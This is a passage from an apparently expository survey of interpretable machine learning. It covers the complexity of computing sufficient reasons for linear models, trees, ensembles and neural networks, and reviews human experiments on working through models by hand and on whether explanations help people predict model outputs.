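| Decision tree | NP-complete | P | Whole model |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete | Whole model |

Finding the smallest reason for one decision of a linear model takes only sorting and adding. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the bank approves applicants who score 6 or more. An applicant with four "yes" answers scores 11, so she can lose up to 5 points and still be approved. Changing the features with weights 1 and 2 to "no" would remove 3 points, but changing the feature with weight 3 as well would remove 6. Her smallest reason therefore consists of the features with weights 5 and 3.

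Explaining the whole linear model requires knowing whether a feature can ever change the decision, for any combination of the others. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is hard using a puzzle called subset sum, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target T. If a model has weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14, plus an extra feature with a weight of ½, and approves at a score of T + ¼, the extra feature can change a decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T. For T = 17 they can (3 + 14), so the global reason must include the extra feature. For T = 16 they can't, so the feature is redundant. A fast method for finding the smallest global reason would therefore solve every subset-sum puzzle quickly.

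Decision trees are different because a computer can compare their leaves in pairs. A set of features fails as a global reason only if two leaves with different outputs have paths that don't conflict on any feature in the set. In the loan tree, an applicant with sufficient income and missed payments ends at "approve" with long employment and at "reject" without it. These two paths agree on income and payments, so those two features are not a global reason. A tree with 4,096 leaves has at most about four million pairs of leaves with different outputs, which a computer can compare quickly. Because the minimal global reason is unique, removing features one at a time always finds it.

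The path from root to leaf is always a sufficient reason for a tree's decision, but it can be longer than necessary. In the loan tree, an applicant whose only "yes" is for a clean payment record has to answer all three questions, although her two "no" answers are enough to reject her. Removing unneeded features one at a time quickly gives a reason that can't be shortened further, but removing them in a different order might have given a shorter one. A computer may have to search exponentially many sets of features to be sure of finding the shortest reason.

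Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for a neural network, both for a single decision and for the whole network. For the whole network, one check per feature is enough, and software called a neural network verifier can attempt each one. For a single decision, the number of checks can grow exponentially. Explaining the whole network is easier by comparison, but even one check may be infeasible if the network is large.

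### Where the order changes

The ranking in the table doesn't hold for every explanation. A feature is *necessary* to a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and *redundant* if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. For the applicant who lacks only long employment, income and payments are necessary, and employment is redundant. For the applicant with three "yes" answers, no feature is necessary or redundant.

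With yes-or-no features, anyone can test whether a feature is necessary to one decision of a neural network by changing it and running the network again. Finding out whether the feature is necessary to every decision is harder (coNP-complete). But redundancy in the same network is harder to check for one decision (Π₂ᴾ-complete) than for the whole network (coNP-complete). In linear models, checking redundancy is coNP-complete at both levels. Counting the share of combinations that leave the output unchanged is also equally hard at both levels, in P for trees and #P-complete for linear models and neural networks.

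The comparison also depends on what "global" means. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) define a global explanation as a set of features with particular values that guarantees a particular output. By this definition, "sufficient income and no missed payments" is a global explanation of approval, and so are the other two pairs of "yes" answers. An earlier version of the paper (2024) notes that the path to any leaf of a tree is such an explanation. For trees, rule lists and ensembles of them, Ordyniak and colleagues give essentially the same complexity results for local and global sufficient explanations, so the gap in difficulty between the two largely disappears.

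Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, look instead for conditions that every input with a given output must meet. If a model approves only men, for example, such a condition exposes the bias. These conditions are hard to compute for neural networks but easy for linear models, where it is enough to break the condition, give the other features their most favourable values and check whether approval is still possible. But a model may have no informative condition of this kind. The loan model has none for approval, because an applicant can lack any one of the three "yes" answers and still get the loan.

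### Ensembles and additive models

An *ensemble* combines several models by a vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find that a single decision is as hard to explain for an ensemble of trees as for a neural network. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, but using fewer of them helps. For a fixed number of trees, checking a reason takes polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with that number.

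Combining just two linear models is enough to make checking hard. Suppose one model approves scores of at least T, the other approves scores of at most T, and an applicant needs both votes. The pair then approves only a score of exactly T, so finding out whether anyone can get a loan means solving a subset-sum problem. The paper recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones on computational grounds, but a person who has to read the trees may well prefer shallow ones.

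Additive models give each feature its own curve. When each feature has only a few possible values, these models resemble linear models, and *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the smallest local reason is easy to find, even if neural networks supply the curves. But deciding whether a feature is redundant for the whole model is coNP-complete.

However, redundancy becomes easy to check if the features vary continuously and the curves are smooth. The score can then take every value in its range, so any feature that affects the score can change the decision for some applicant, unless the model gives everyone the same decision. According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, though, the hardness results for linear models also hold for continuous inputs. The later result that redundancy is easy to check looks right, because the subset-sum proof needs the gaps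 between whole numbers and continuous features fill them. Linear models are therefore harder to explain globally than locally when their features are yes-or-no questions, but not when all of them are continuous measurements.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason allows no exceptions, even for combinations of feature values that never occur, so it can be very long. A relaxed version requires only that the output stay the same with at least a chosen probability. Its global form averages this probability over all inputs.

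Suppose the eight loan applicants are equally common, and we draw two at random who give the same answers on a set S of features. The probability that they get the same decision is 0.5 if S is empty, 0.625 if it contains one feature, 0.75 if two and 1 if all three. If we require a probability of only 0.75, each of the three pairs of features is a minimal global reason, so the global reason is no longer unique. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that there can be exponentially many minimal global reasons.

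A minimal set of features is still easy to find for a whole model, because fixing another feature never lowers the average share of applicants with the same outcome. For a single decision, fixing another feature can lower the share. For example, the applicant who lacks only long employment was approved. Half of all applicants share her outcome, but only a quarter of those with short employment do. So someone who removes features from a local reason one at a time may reach a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though two could be removed together.

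The 2026 paper proves that if the only inputs that count are the records in a fixed dataset, a minimal global reason of this relaxed kind can be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding a minimal local reason remains hard for neural networks and ensembles of trees even then. The global guarantee covers only those records, and Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that when there are many features, a dataset contains a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. They allow every combination of values but require the features to be independent of one another, which rules out related features such as income and tax bills.

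Koriche and Bounia's method queries the model and, with high probability, finds a set of at most k features that is within a margin ε of the best possible. It is designed to catch features that matter only together. If a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two answers is "yes", neither answer alone helps to predict the output, so a method that adds the best single feature at each step has no basis for choosing either. In experiments with neural networks, the new method found the best set more often than a step-by-step method, especially for larger k. Its running-time bound contains the term (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. With yes-or-no features, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, this term is ten billion. Koriche and Bounia want small sets anyway, because psychological research suggests that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once.

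### What a person gets from a sufficient reason

All these results measure how hard it is to compute an explanation, not how hard it is to understand one. Bassan, Amir and Katz call a model interpretable when a computer can produce its explanations efficiently, an idea they take from Barceló and colleagues (2020). The loan model's global reason is the list "income, payments, employment". A bank that required all three "yes" answers would have the same list, and so would a bank that required only one. A reader can see from the list which features matter but not how they combine. Bassan, Huang and Katz also concede that strict global reasons often include nearly every feature.

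Knowing which features are missing from the list may be more useful. If gender is absent, no decision depends directly on it, although another feature may still act as a substitute for it.

Bassan, Amir and Katz also take their result on linear models as support for Molnar's view that weights help more with single decisions than with a model's overall behaviour. This support is weak, because Molnar worried that nobody can picture many features at once, while the proof is about rare combinations that land almost exactly on the threshold. The proof also needs weights with many digits. If a linear model has 50 yes-or-no features with whole-number weights from 1 to 100, its score can take at most 5,001 values. A computer can work out which of these values are attainable, and use them to find the redundant features, without going through every combination.

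A computer can still find short reasons in a decision tree despite NP-completeness, because it can check any given set of features quickly and so can try all the small ones. With 20 features there are 21,700 sets of five or fewer, and with 100 features about 79 million. The search becomes impractical only when the smallest reason is long, and few people would want to read a long reason. This method helps less with a neural network, where each check is itself a coNP-complete problem.

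## When can a person work through a model by hand?

A person can check a single output by repeating the model's calculation. They don't have to search for the shortest explanation, as the computer in the previous section did. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to verify that the score follows from the client's record, and to argue about how much a small change in the record would have changed the score.

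Working through a model by hand is simulatability in Lipton's strict sense. In a looser sense, a person only has to predict the output, without doing the calculation. A person can have either ability without the other. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions about time series, which are measurements taken one after another. Among those who had seen only correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them could state the AI's rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In a group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but nine of them predicted less than 80% of the decisions. Some of the mismatch may be because a rule about unfamiliar data is hard to put into a few sentences.

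Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable" time for the calculation is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude is the difference between a minute and about seventeen hours, so experiments have to narrow the range.

### The size of a model and the work for one decision

In a decision tree, Lipton's two measures, total size and work per prediction, drift apart as the number of features grows. The loan tree has five tests, of which each applicant meets two or three. Suppose the bank now has nine yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least five "yes" answers. Five answers of one kind decide the outcome, so an applicant meets between five and nine tests. But the tree needs a separate test for every sequence of answers that leaves the outcome open, and there are 251 such sequences. For a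 rule that requires m "yes" answers out of 2m − 1:

tests in the tree = (2m)! / (m! · m!) − 1

| Rule | Tests in the tree | Tests for one decision | Additions in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| At least 5 of 9 | 251 | 5 to 9 | 8 |
| At least 10 of 19 | 184,755 | 10 to 19 | 18 |

Asking the questions in another order doesn't make the tree smaller, because no path can end before one side has a majority. Printed with fifty tests to a page, the last tree would fill almost 3,700 pages. A person could still follow one path through it in a few minutes if each test were printed with the page number of the next.

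The last column shows how much the way a rule is written affects whether a person can work through it. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) describes the majority rule as a sum score with a threshold, like an exam with one point per item and a pass mark at half. In this form a person can take in the whole rule at once, even with 19 questions. A third way to write the five-of-nine rule is as a vote among nine trees of one test each. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that seven trees would also be enough, but they would have to be larger. When there are two fewer trees than features, the bound on the size of each tree grows with the square of the number of features.

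Some rules are shorter as a tree than as a weighted sum. One example is the bank that judges existing customers only on their payment record and new customers only on their employment. A tree for this rule has three tests and uses two per decision, but no weighted sum with a threshold can express it. The bank approves an existing customer with a clean record and short employment, and a new customer with missed payments and long employment. It rejects an existing customer with missed payments and long employment, and a new customer with a clean record and short employment. Each pair contains one existing customer, one clean record and one long employment, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total score. But if both approved customers reached the threshold and both rejected customers fell below it, the approved pair would have the higher total.

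The work also depends on how a person has to read the rules. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares two formats. In a decision list, the first rule that fits the case applies, so someone who explains a decision by the tenth rule must also show why the first nine didn't fit. In a decision set, the rules have no order, and the rule that fits explains the decision by itself. But if no rule fits, the explanation is as long as the whole set. Researchers don't agree on what to count along a path in a tree. According to *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), some count the distinct features rather than the steps, and two trees that always give the same predictions can still differ in how a person evaluates them.

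Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's response times to choose between such measures. They trained 500 accurate decision trees on each dataset and timed machine learning researchers working out the trees' outputs. After each round, a search procedure used the times to choose the next tree to test. The search arrived at a tree with few nodes and short paths on data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, but at one with few features on census data. Neither of Lipton's measures therefore predicts speed on every dataset. Participants saw values only for the features that the tree used, so fewer features also meant a shorter list to look through, which may explain the census result. The study was small, partly because a pilot with online workers had produced times too variable to be useful.

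### Trees, regressions and small neural networks

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each person received three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three nodes per hidden layer. The researchers had trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features, labelled only a, b, c and so on.

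Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the logistic regression, they used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add up the products and a constant, convert the total into a probability, and answer "yes" if it was above 0.5. For the neural network, they filled in the same worksheet for every node, with one page per layer. In the "what if" task that followed, participants gave the output for a slightly changed input. They could see their earlier figures for the regression and the network, but had no blanks for a new calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

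| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did better with the tree than with the other two models on both tasks. They did better with the regression than with the network on the changed input, but the difference between those two on the original input could be due to chance, as could the network's 54%. Slack and colleagues conclude that people can interpret trees and logistic regressions locally, but not neural networks.

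These percentages probably overstate how many people could run the models. If everyone who failed to follow a model guessed, and half of the guesses were right, only about 54% of participants worked through the tree, 27% the regression and 20% the network. The worksheet also made the task harder than necessary by having participants raise 2.7 to a power, for which the instructions suggested Google's search bar. Participants could have just checked the sign of the total, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero.

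The network took noticeably longer than the other models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. For every model, people took much less time on the changed input than on the original. Slack and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reasoned from their earlier work instead of starting again. For the network, where accuracy was close to chance, it may equally mean that they gave up. Outside a paid study, few people might persist even that long. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people made decisions using a tree, a decision list or a simplified neural network, and rated the tree and the list as easier to use than the network. After seeing the full network, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had had to use it.

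To compare different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to produce an output. In a tree, each test takes three operations: fetch a value, check whether the path has reached a leaf, and choose a branch. The leaf adds two more. An input that passes through five tests therefore takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten in the same tree takes 32. The five-of-nine tree takes between 17 and 29 operations per input, although it has 251 tests.

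Participants took longer as the operation count rose. Their accuracy also fell with the count for trees, but showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. The counts varied less within these two types, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets at all. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that takes more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so the difficulty could come from networks themselves rather than the number of operations. The count also treats all operations as equal, although seeing that a path has reached a leaf takes less effort than multiplying two decimals.

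### What slows people down

The number of steps is only one kind of complexity. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds in decision sets. They wrote the rules but presented them as what a machine had learned about the food preferences or medical needs of aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it rains. The three tasks were to find a recommendation that fits the rules, to check a given one, and to say whether changing an observation would change whether it fits.

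The researchers ran six experiments with 150 recruits each but analyzed only 367 of the 900 people, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Each extra line in a decision set added about one second to the response time, each extra term in a rule's conclusion about two, and each newly defined concept about six. The effects of length were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings (food and medicine), while the effect of new concepts was reliable in both. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made no reliable difference.

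A bank might introduce a new concept by defining a "steady" applicant as one with no missed payments and long employment, then using "steady" in its other rules. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out such definitions in full, perhaps because they could find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones.

None of these complications had a significant effect on accuracy, whereas Slack and colleagues found more errors on longer paths. The two results are compatible because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy dropped sharply. Lage and colleagues had also excluded the people most likely to make mistakes. The question about a changed observation did lower accuracy, and it took 9 to 21 seconds longer than finding a recommendation.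 In the study by Slack and colleagues, the corresponding task was the quicker one, but their participants had already worked out the original output. Lage and colleagues' participants had to consider both the old case and the new one.

### Rough arithmetic and memory

Many people avoid exact calculation when a rough one seems good enough. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while they used a small tree or a linear model that approximated a neural network. The network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. With the linear model, some students multiplied weights by values, ignored the small products, and judged only whether the total was clearly above or below zero. Others remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative, and looked at bars showing which features were high. Both shortcuts fail when the total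 is close to zero. One student said that in such cases "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". With the tree, students followed the path.

A larger experiment had 340 participants, after another 300 had failed a comprehension test. The trees were two or three levels deep, and the linear models had three or six weights. Participants predicted the network's output, sometimes with the tree or weights in view and sometimes from memory. The tree group was right for 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines with the tree in view, and for 64% of both from memory. The linear-model group did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. From memory, they were right for 72% of the wines, compared with 64% for the tree group. With the explanation in view, however, they were right for 66% of the mushrooms, compared with 79% for the tree group, probably because the mushroom features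 combine in less linear ways and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. A participant who applied the tree or weights perfectly would have been right only 90% of the time, because the trees and linear models agreed with the network on 90% of the cases.

The larger trees and linear models were not significantly harder than the smaller ones, but even the larger ones were small. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer simulation of their participants. For the wines, whose features have large values, simulated rough arithmetic was right 48% of the time, while a general impression of which features were high or low was right 73% of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic was right 63% of the time and the general impression 53%. These figures describe the simulation rather than people, but they suggest that doing the sum in your head can be less accurate than relying on a general impression.

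### Do people decide better with a model they can work through?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model is easy to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

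The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. The other model adds six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights (a clear model), and others saw only the inputs and the prediction (a black box). Every participant saw all eight features of each apartment, and on typical apartments both models predicted the same price after rounding. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from how the model was presented.

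In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Another group had no model. As expected, people with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but those with the clear eight-feature model guessed worse than people who saw no weights.

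People given the clear two-feature model made estimates that were as far from its predictions as those of people given the eight-feature black box. On typical apartments, the clear model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. Participants did report slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because each bathroom adds $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people with a black box. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. For this apartment, the group without a model made the best estimates, and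 people with clear models did worse than people with black boxes.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, then revised it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

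Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labeling the black box a "model" or a "human expert" made no difference either. This time, however, people with clear models were no worse than people with black boxes at correcting the model's mistakes.

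Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate beforehand prevented this. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with a clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with a black box, but the difference was no longer significant when they saw the warning. The harm from clear models appeared in three of the four experiments and went away under the two conditions that drew attention to the apartment, so distraction is a plausible cause.

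The experiments tested members of the public on one linear model, so a professional valuer might behave differently. The researchers had found the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, because the price it assigned to a bathroom showed them where it would go wrong. The weights are therefore useful to someone looking for weaknesses before anyone relies on the model, even though they distracted participants from an odd apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until they want to see them.

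### What a person needs

A person needs a model's input and parameters to work through it by hand, so people with a black box could only guess. The parameters also have to be few, but the experiments don't give a single limit. When predicting apartment prices, people could manage two weights but not eight. Most people could follow a tree with far more than eight tests in total, because they needed only one path through it.

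The layout must also suit the task. In the pilot studies for the decision sets, Lage and colleagues found that time and accuracy changed with the position of each block on the screen, the colours, and whether the rules appeared as separate lines or as paragraphs. To work through a model with several layers, a person also needs space to write down intermediate results. The worksheets provided this space for the first calculation but not for the second.

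As with the unlabelled loan data, a person can do the calculation without knowing what the features mean, and Slack and colleagues' participants managed with features labelled a, b and c. But only someone who knows what bedrooms and bathrooms are can notice that one bedroom with three bathrooms is odd. A defence lawyer with unlabelled columns couldn't spot that the record behind a risk score belonged to somebody else.

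## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Nobody can run a large neural network on paper, but people may still learn to predict its outputs from examples and explanations. Simulatability in this looser sense gives researchers a way to test explanations. If an explanation conveys something true and usable about a model, people who have read it should predict the model better than people who haven't. The difference is the *simulatability gain*:

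gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests of this kind. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one. With the loan model, a participant might read that it approved an applicant with short employment because of her income and payment record, and then have to name a change that would make it reject her.

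Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task. They showed participants an altered input and asked them to predict the model's output, such as whether a loan applicant would still be approved if she had missed a payment. Predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than edits. Work on language models, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), has adopted this version.

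### How a test can mislead

Hase and Bansal found several faults in earlier tests, including explanations that gave away the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test has this problem because the person sees an explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict. A LIME explanation comes with a predicted probability, so participants can read off the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which explanations only encode the model's output, so users would predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

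Another fault was the lack of a proper baseline. People can often predict a model fairly well from examples alone. In Hase and Bansal's own experiment, participants who had seen no explanations correctly predicted 71% of a model's outputs on census records. If people with explanations scored 80% on the same task, they would beat a coin toss by 30 points but beat people without explanations by only nine.

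People can also score well by ignoring the model and guessing the true answer. The census model was right about 83% of the time, so someone who always knew the true answer would correctly predict about 83% of its outputs on a random sample of records.

Such faults persist in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), where participants predicted models' outputs for 20 texts from each of two datasets while looking at an explanation. The researchers had picked texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so participants could get a high score just by knowing the right labels.

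### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal used two neural networks. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was favourable, and the other judged from a census record whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation:

- *LIME* gave the weights of five words or other features.
- *Anchor* gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same.
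- *Prototype* showed the most similar of a set of typical cases. It used a separate network that classifies inputs by their similarity to such cases.
- *Decision boundary* showed a series of small edits that led to the opposite output.
- *Composite* combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and had practised the procedure. Each worked with one dataset and one kind of explanation, and ten came back for a second combination. After exclusions, this gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The forward test had four phases:

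1. Participants studied 16 examples with the right answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2. The new inputs came without explanations, so participants could not simply read off the answers. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original input.

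The researchers also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which meant that a person who always guessed the true answer would score 50%. Half of the alterations changed the model's output. Participants had to answer every item. If they could skip some, an explanation that covers only a few cases would look better than it is.

The table shows the gains in percentage points. The two middle columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets, so every response counts twice. Bold marks gains statistically significant at the 5% level.

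| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

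Only two of the 20 gains are distinguishable from zero, and their sizes are uncertain. The 95% interval for LIME on census records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for prototypes in the counterfactual test runs from about 1 to 18. Explanations may also have helped in the other cases. For LIME on film reviews, the interval runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a gain of ten points is still possible.

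The number of comparisons weakens the two positive results. If no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 comparisons would still come out significant at the 5% level. A common correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for the ten comparisons in each half of the table. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes, so neither result meets it. Hase and Bansal did not apply such a correction, but they advised caution because of the wide intervals.

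Colin and colleagues also object that participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them, on the same inputs, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A control group that went through all four phases without explanations would have shown how much. Practice would make explanations look more helpful than they are, so this objection casts more doubt on the two positive results than on the rest.

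Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets. The composite explanations also rated well, although they produced no clear gain. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A researcher who only asks people whether an explanation helped may therefore get the wrong answer.

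### Do explanations of old cases help with new ones?

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people had to apply explanations of 16 cases to cases they had not seen, and no method reliably improved their predictions. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The counterfactual test makes this easier because the explanation stays in view and the new input resembles the old one. The model classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as favourable. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the altered version kept both words. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers about the altered version were right, compared with three of six before the explanations.

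Even a small change to an input can mean that a local explanation no longer applies. For a review that called a film "bittersweet", Anchor's rule was that the model classifies reviews with this word as positive. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied. Across all the methods, participants gave only seven right answers out of 13 on this item. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in simulations and then with real users that faithfulness mattered for forward simulation and robustness for counterfactual simulation. A robust explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, which helps someone who has to apply it to a similar input.

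Studies with images have also had mixed results. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?", by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs, 50 for training and then 50 for the test. Workers who got no feedback in training predicted the model's exact answer 21.27% of the time in the test. Those who were shown the model's answer after each training photograph did so 51.11% of the time. They had learned its habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows.

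Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that adding explanations to feedback brought no detectable improvement in workers' predictions. Some workers saw the model's confidence in its top five answers, and others saw maps of the parts of the photograph that it relied on. Showing the explanations throughout rather than only in training made no significant difference. Hase and Bansal write that no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues' feedback-only group comes close to this control. An explanation that gave away the answer would have raised the scores, so such leaks can't account for the lack of an effect.

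Colin and colleagues did find gains. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with two classes of image and three rounds. In each round, participants saw five training images with the model's outputs, then seven new test images without explanations. They could look back at the training images during the test. Some groups' training images also came with heatmaps marking the parts of an image that influenced the output. Each person was in only one group, so practice affected all groups alike. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

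| Task | No heatmaps | Best of six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% |

Picking the best of six methods overstates how much heatmaps help, but three methods reliably beat the baseline in each task, though only SmoothGrad did so in both. The simplest method, which maps the model's sensitivity to each pixel, did best on leaves but was among the worst on huskies and wolves. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. These did not help people with huskies and wolves, so the gains there probably didn't come from paying more attention to the pictures.

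The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A viewer who sees snow highlighted in many heatmaps can work out a rule that applies to every image. These local explanations carried over to new images because they all reflected the same global fact. Fox heatmaps are harder to use. A highlighted ear shows which part of the image the model used, but not whether the ear's shape, colour or size matters. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This fits their account, though three tasks are limited evidence for such a pattern.

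Commonly used measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested the role of correctness directly, with 200 people and a simulated AI whose rule the researchers wrote. The AI sorted curves by whether they contained a particular peak or valley, and a heatmap marked its location. Participants had 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it. The heatmaps stayed in view during the test, but they didn't reveal the answer because they marked peaks and valleys the same way.

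| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the two lowest groups did clearly worse than the first. Even with perfect heatmaps, more than half of the participants predicted less than 80% of the outputs, and many of them did little better than guessing. Every group had heatmaps, so the study shows that people predict worse with bad heatmaps than with good ones, but not whether good heatmaps are better than none. The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

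Gains can be much larger when the explanation concerns the same case that people have to predict. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's path, predicted its next move, read an explanation of its behaviour and predicted again. With the paper's proposed explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high as with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. The participants knew nothing about the agent's pattern beforehand, so an explanation could add a lot. The experiment didn't test whether they could apply the explanation to another path.

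Günther and colleagues' theorem is a reason to expect that people will struggle to predict a model's outputs on new inputs, since SHAP values and gradients for one input may leave every output possible on others. People can still make a good guess from them if the model happens to be simple, as the husky model was.

### Local against global explanations

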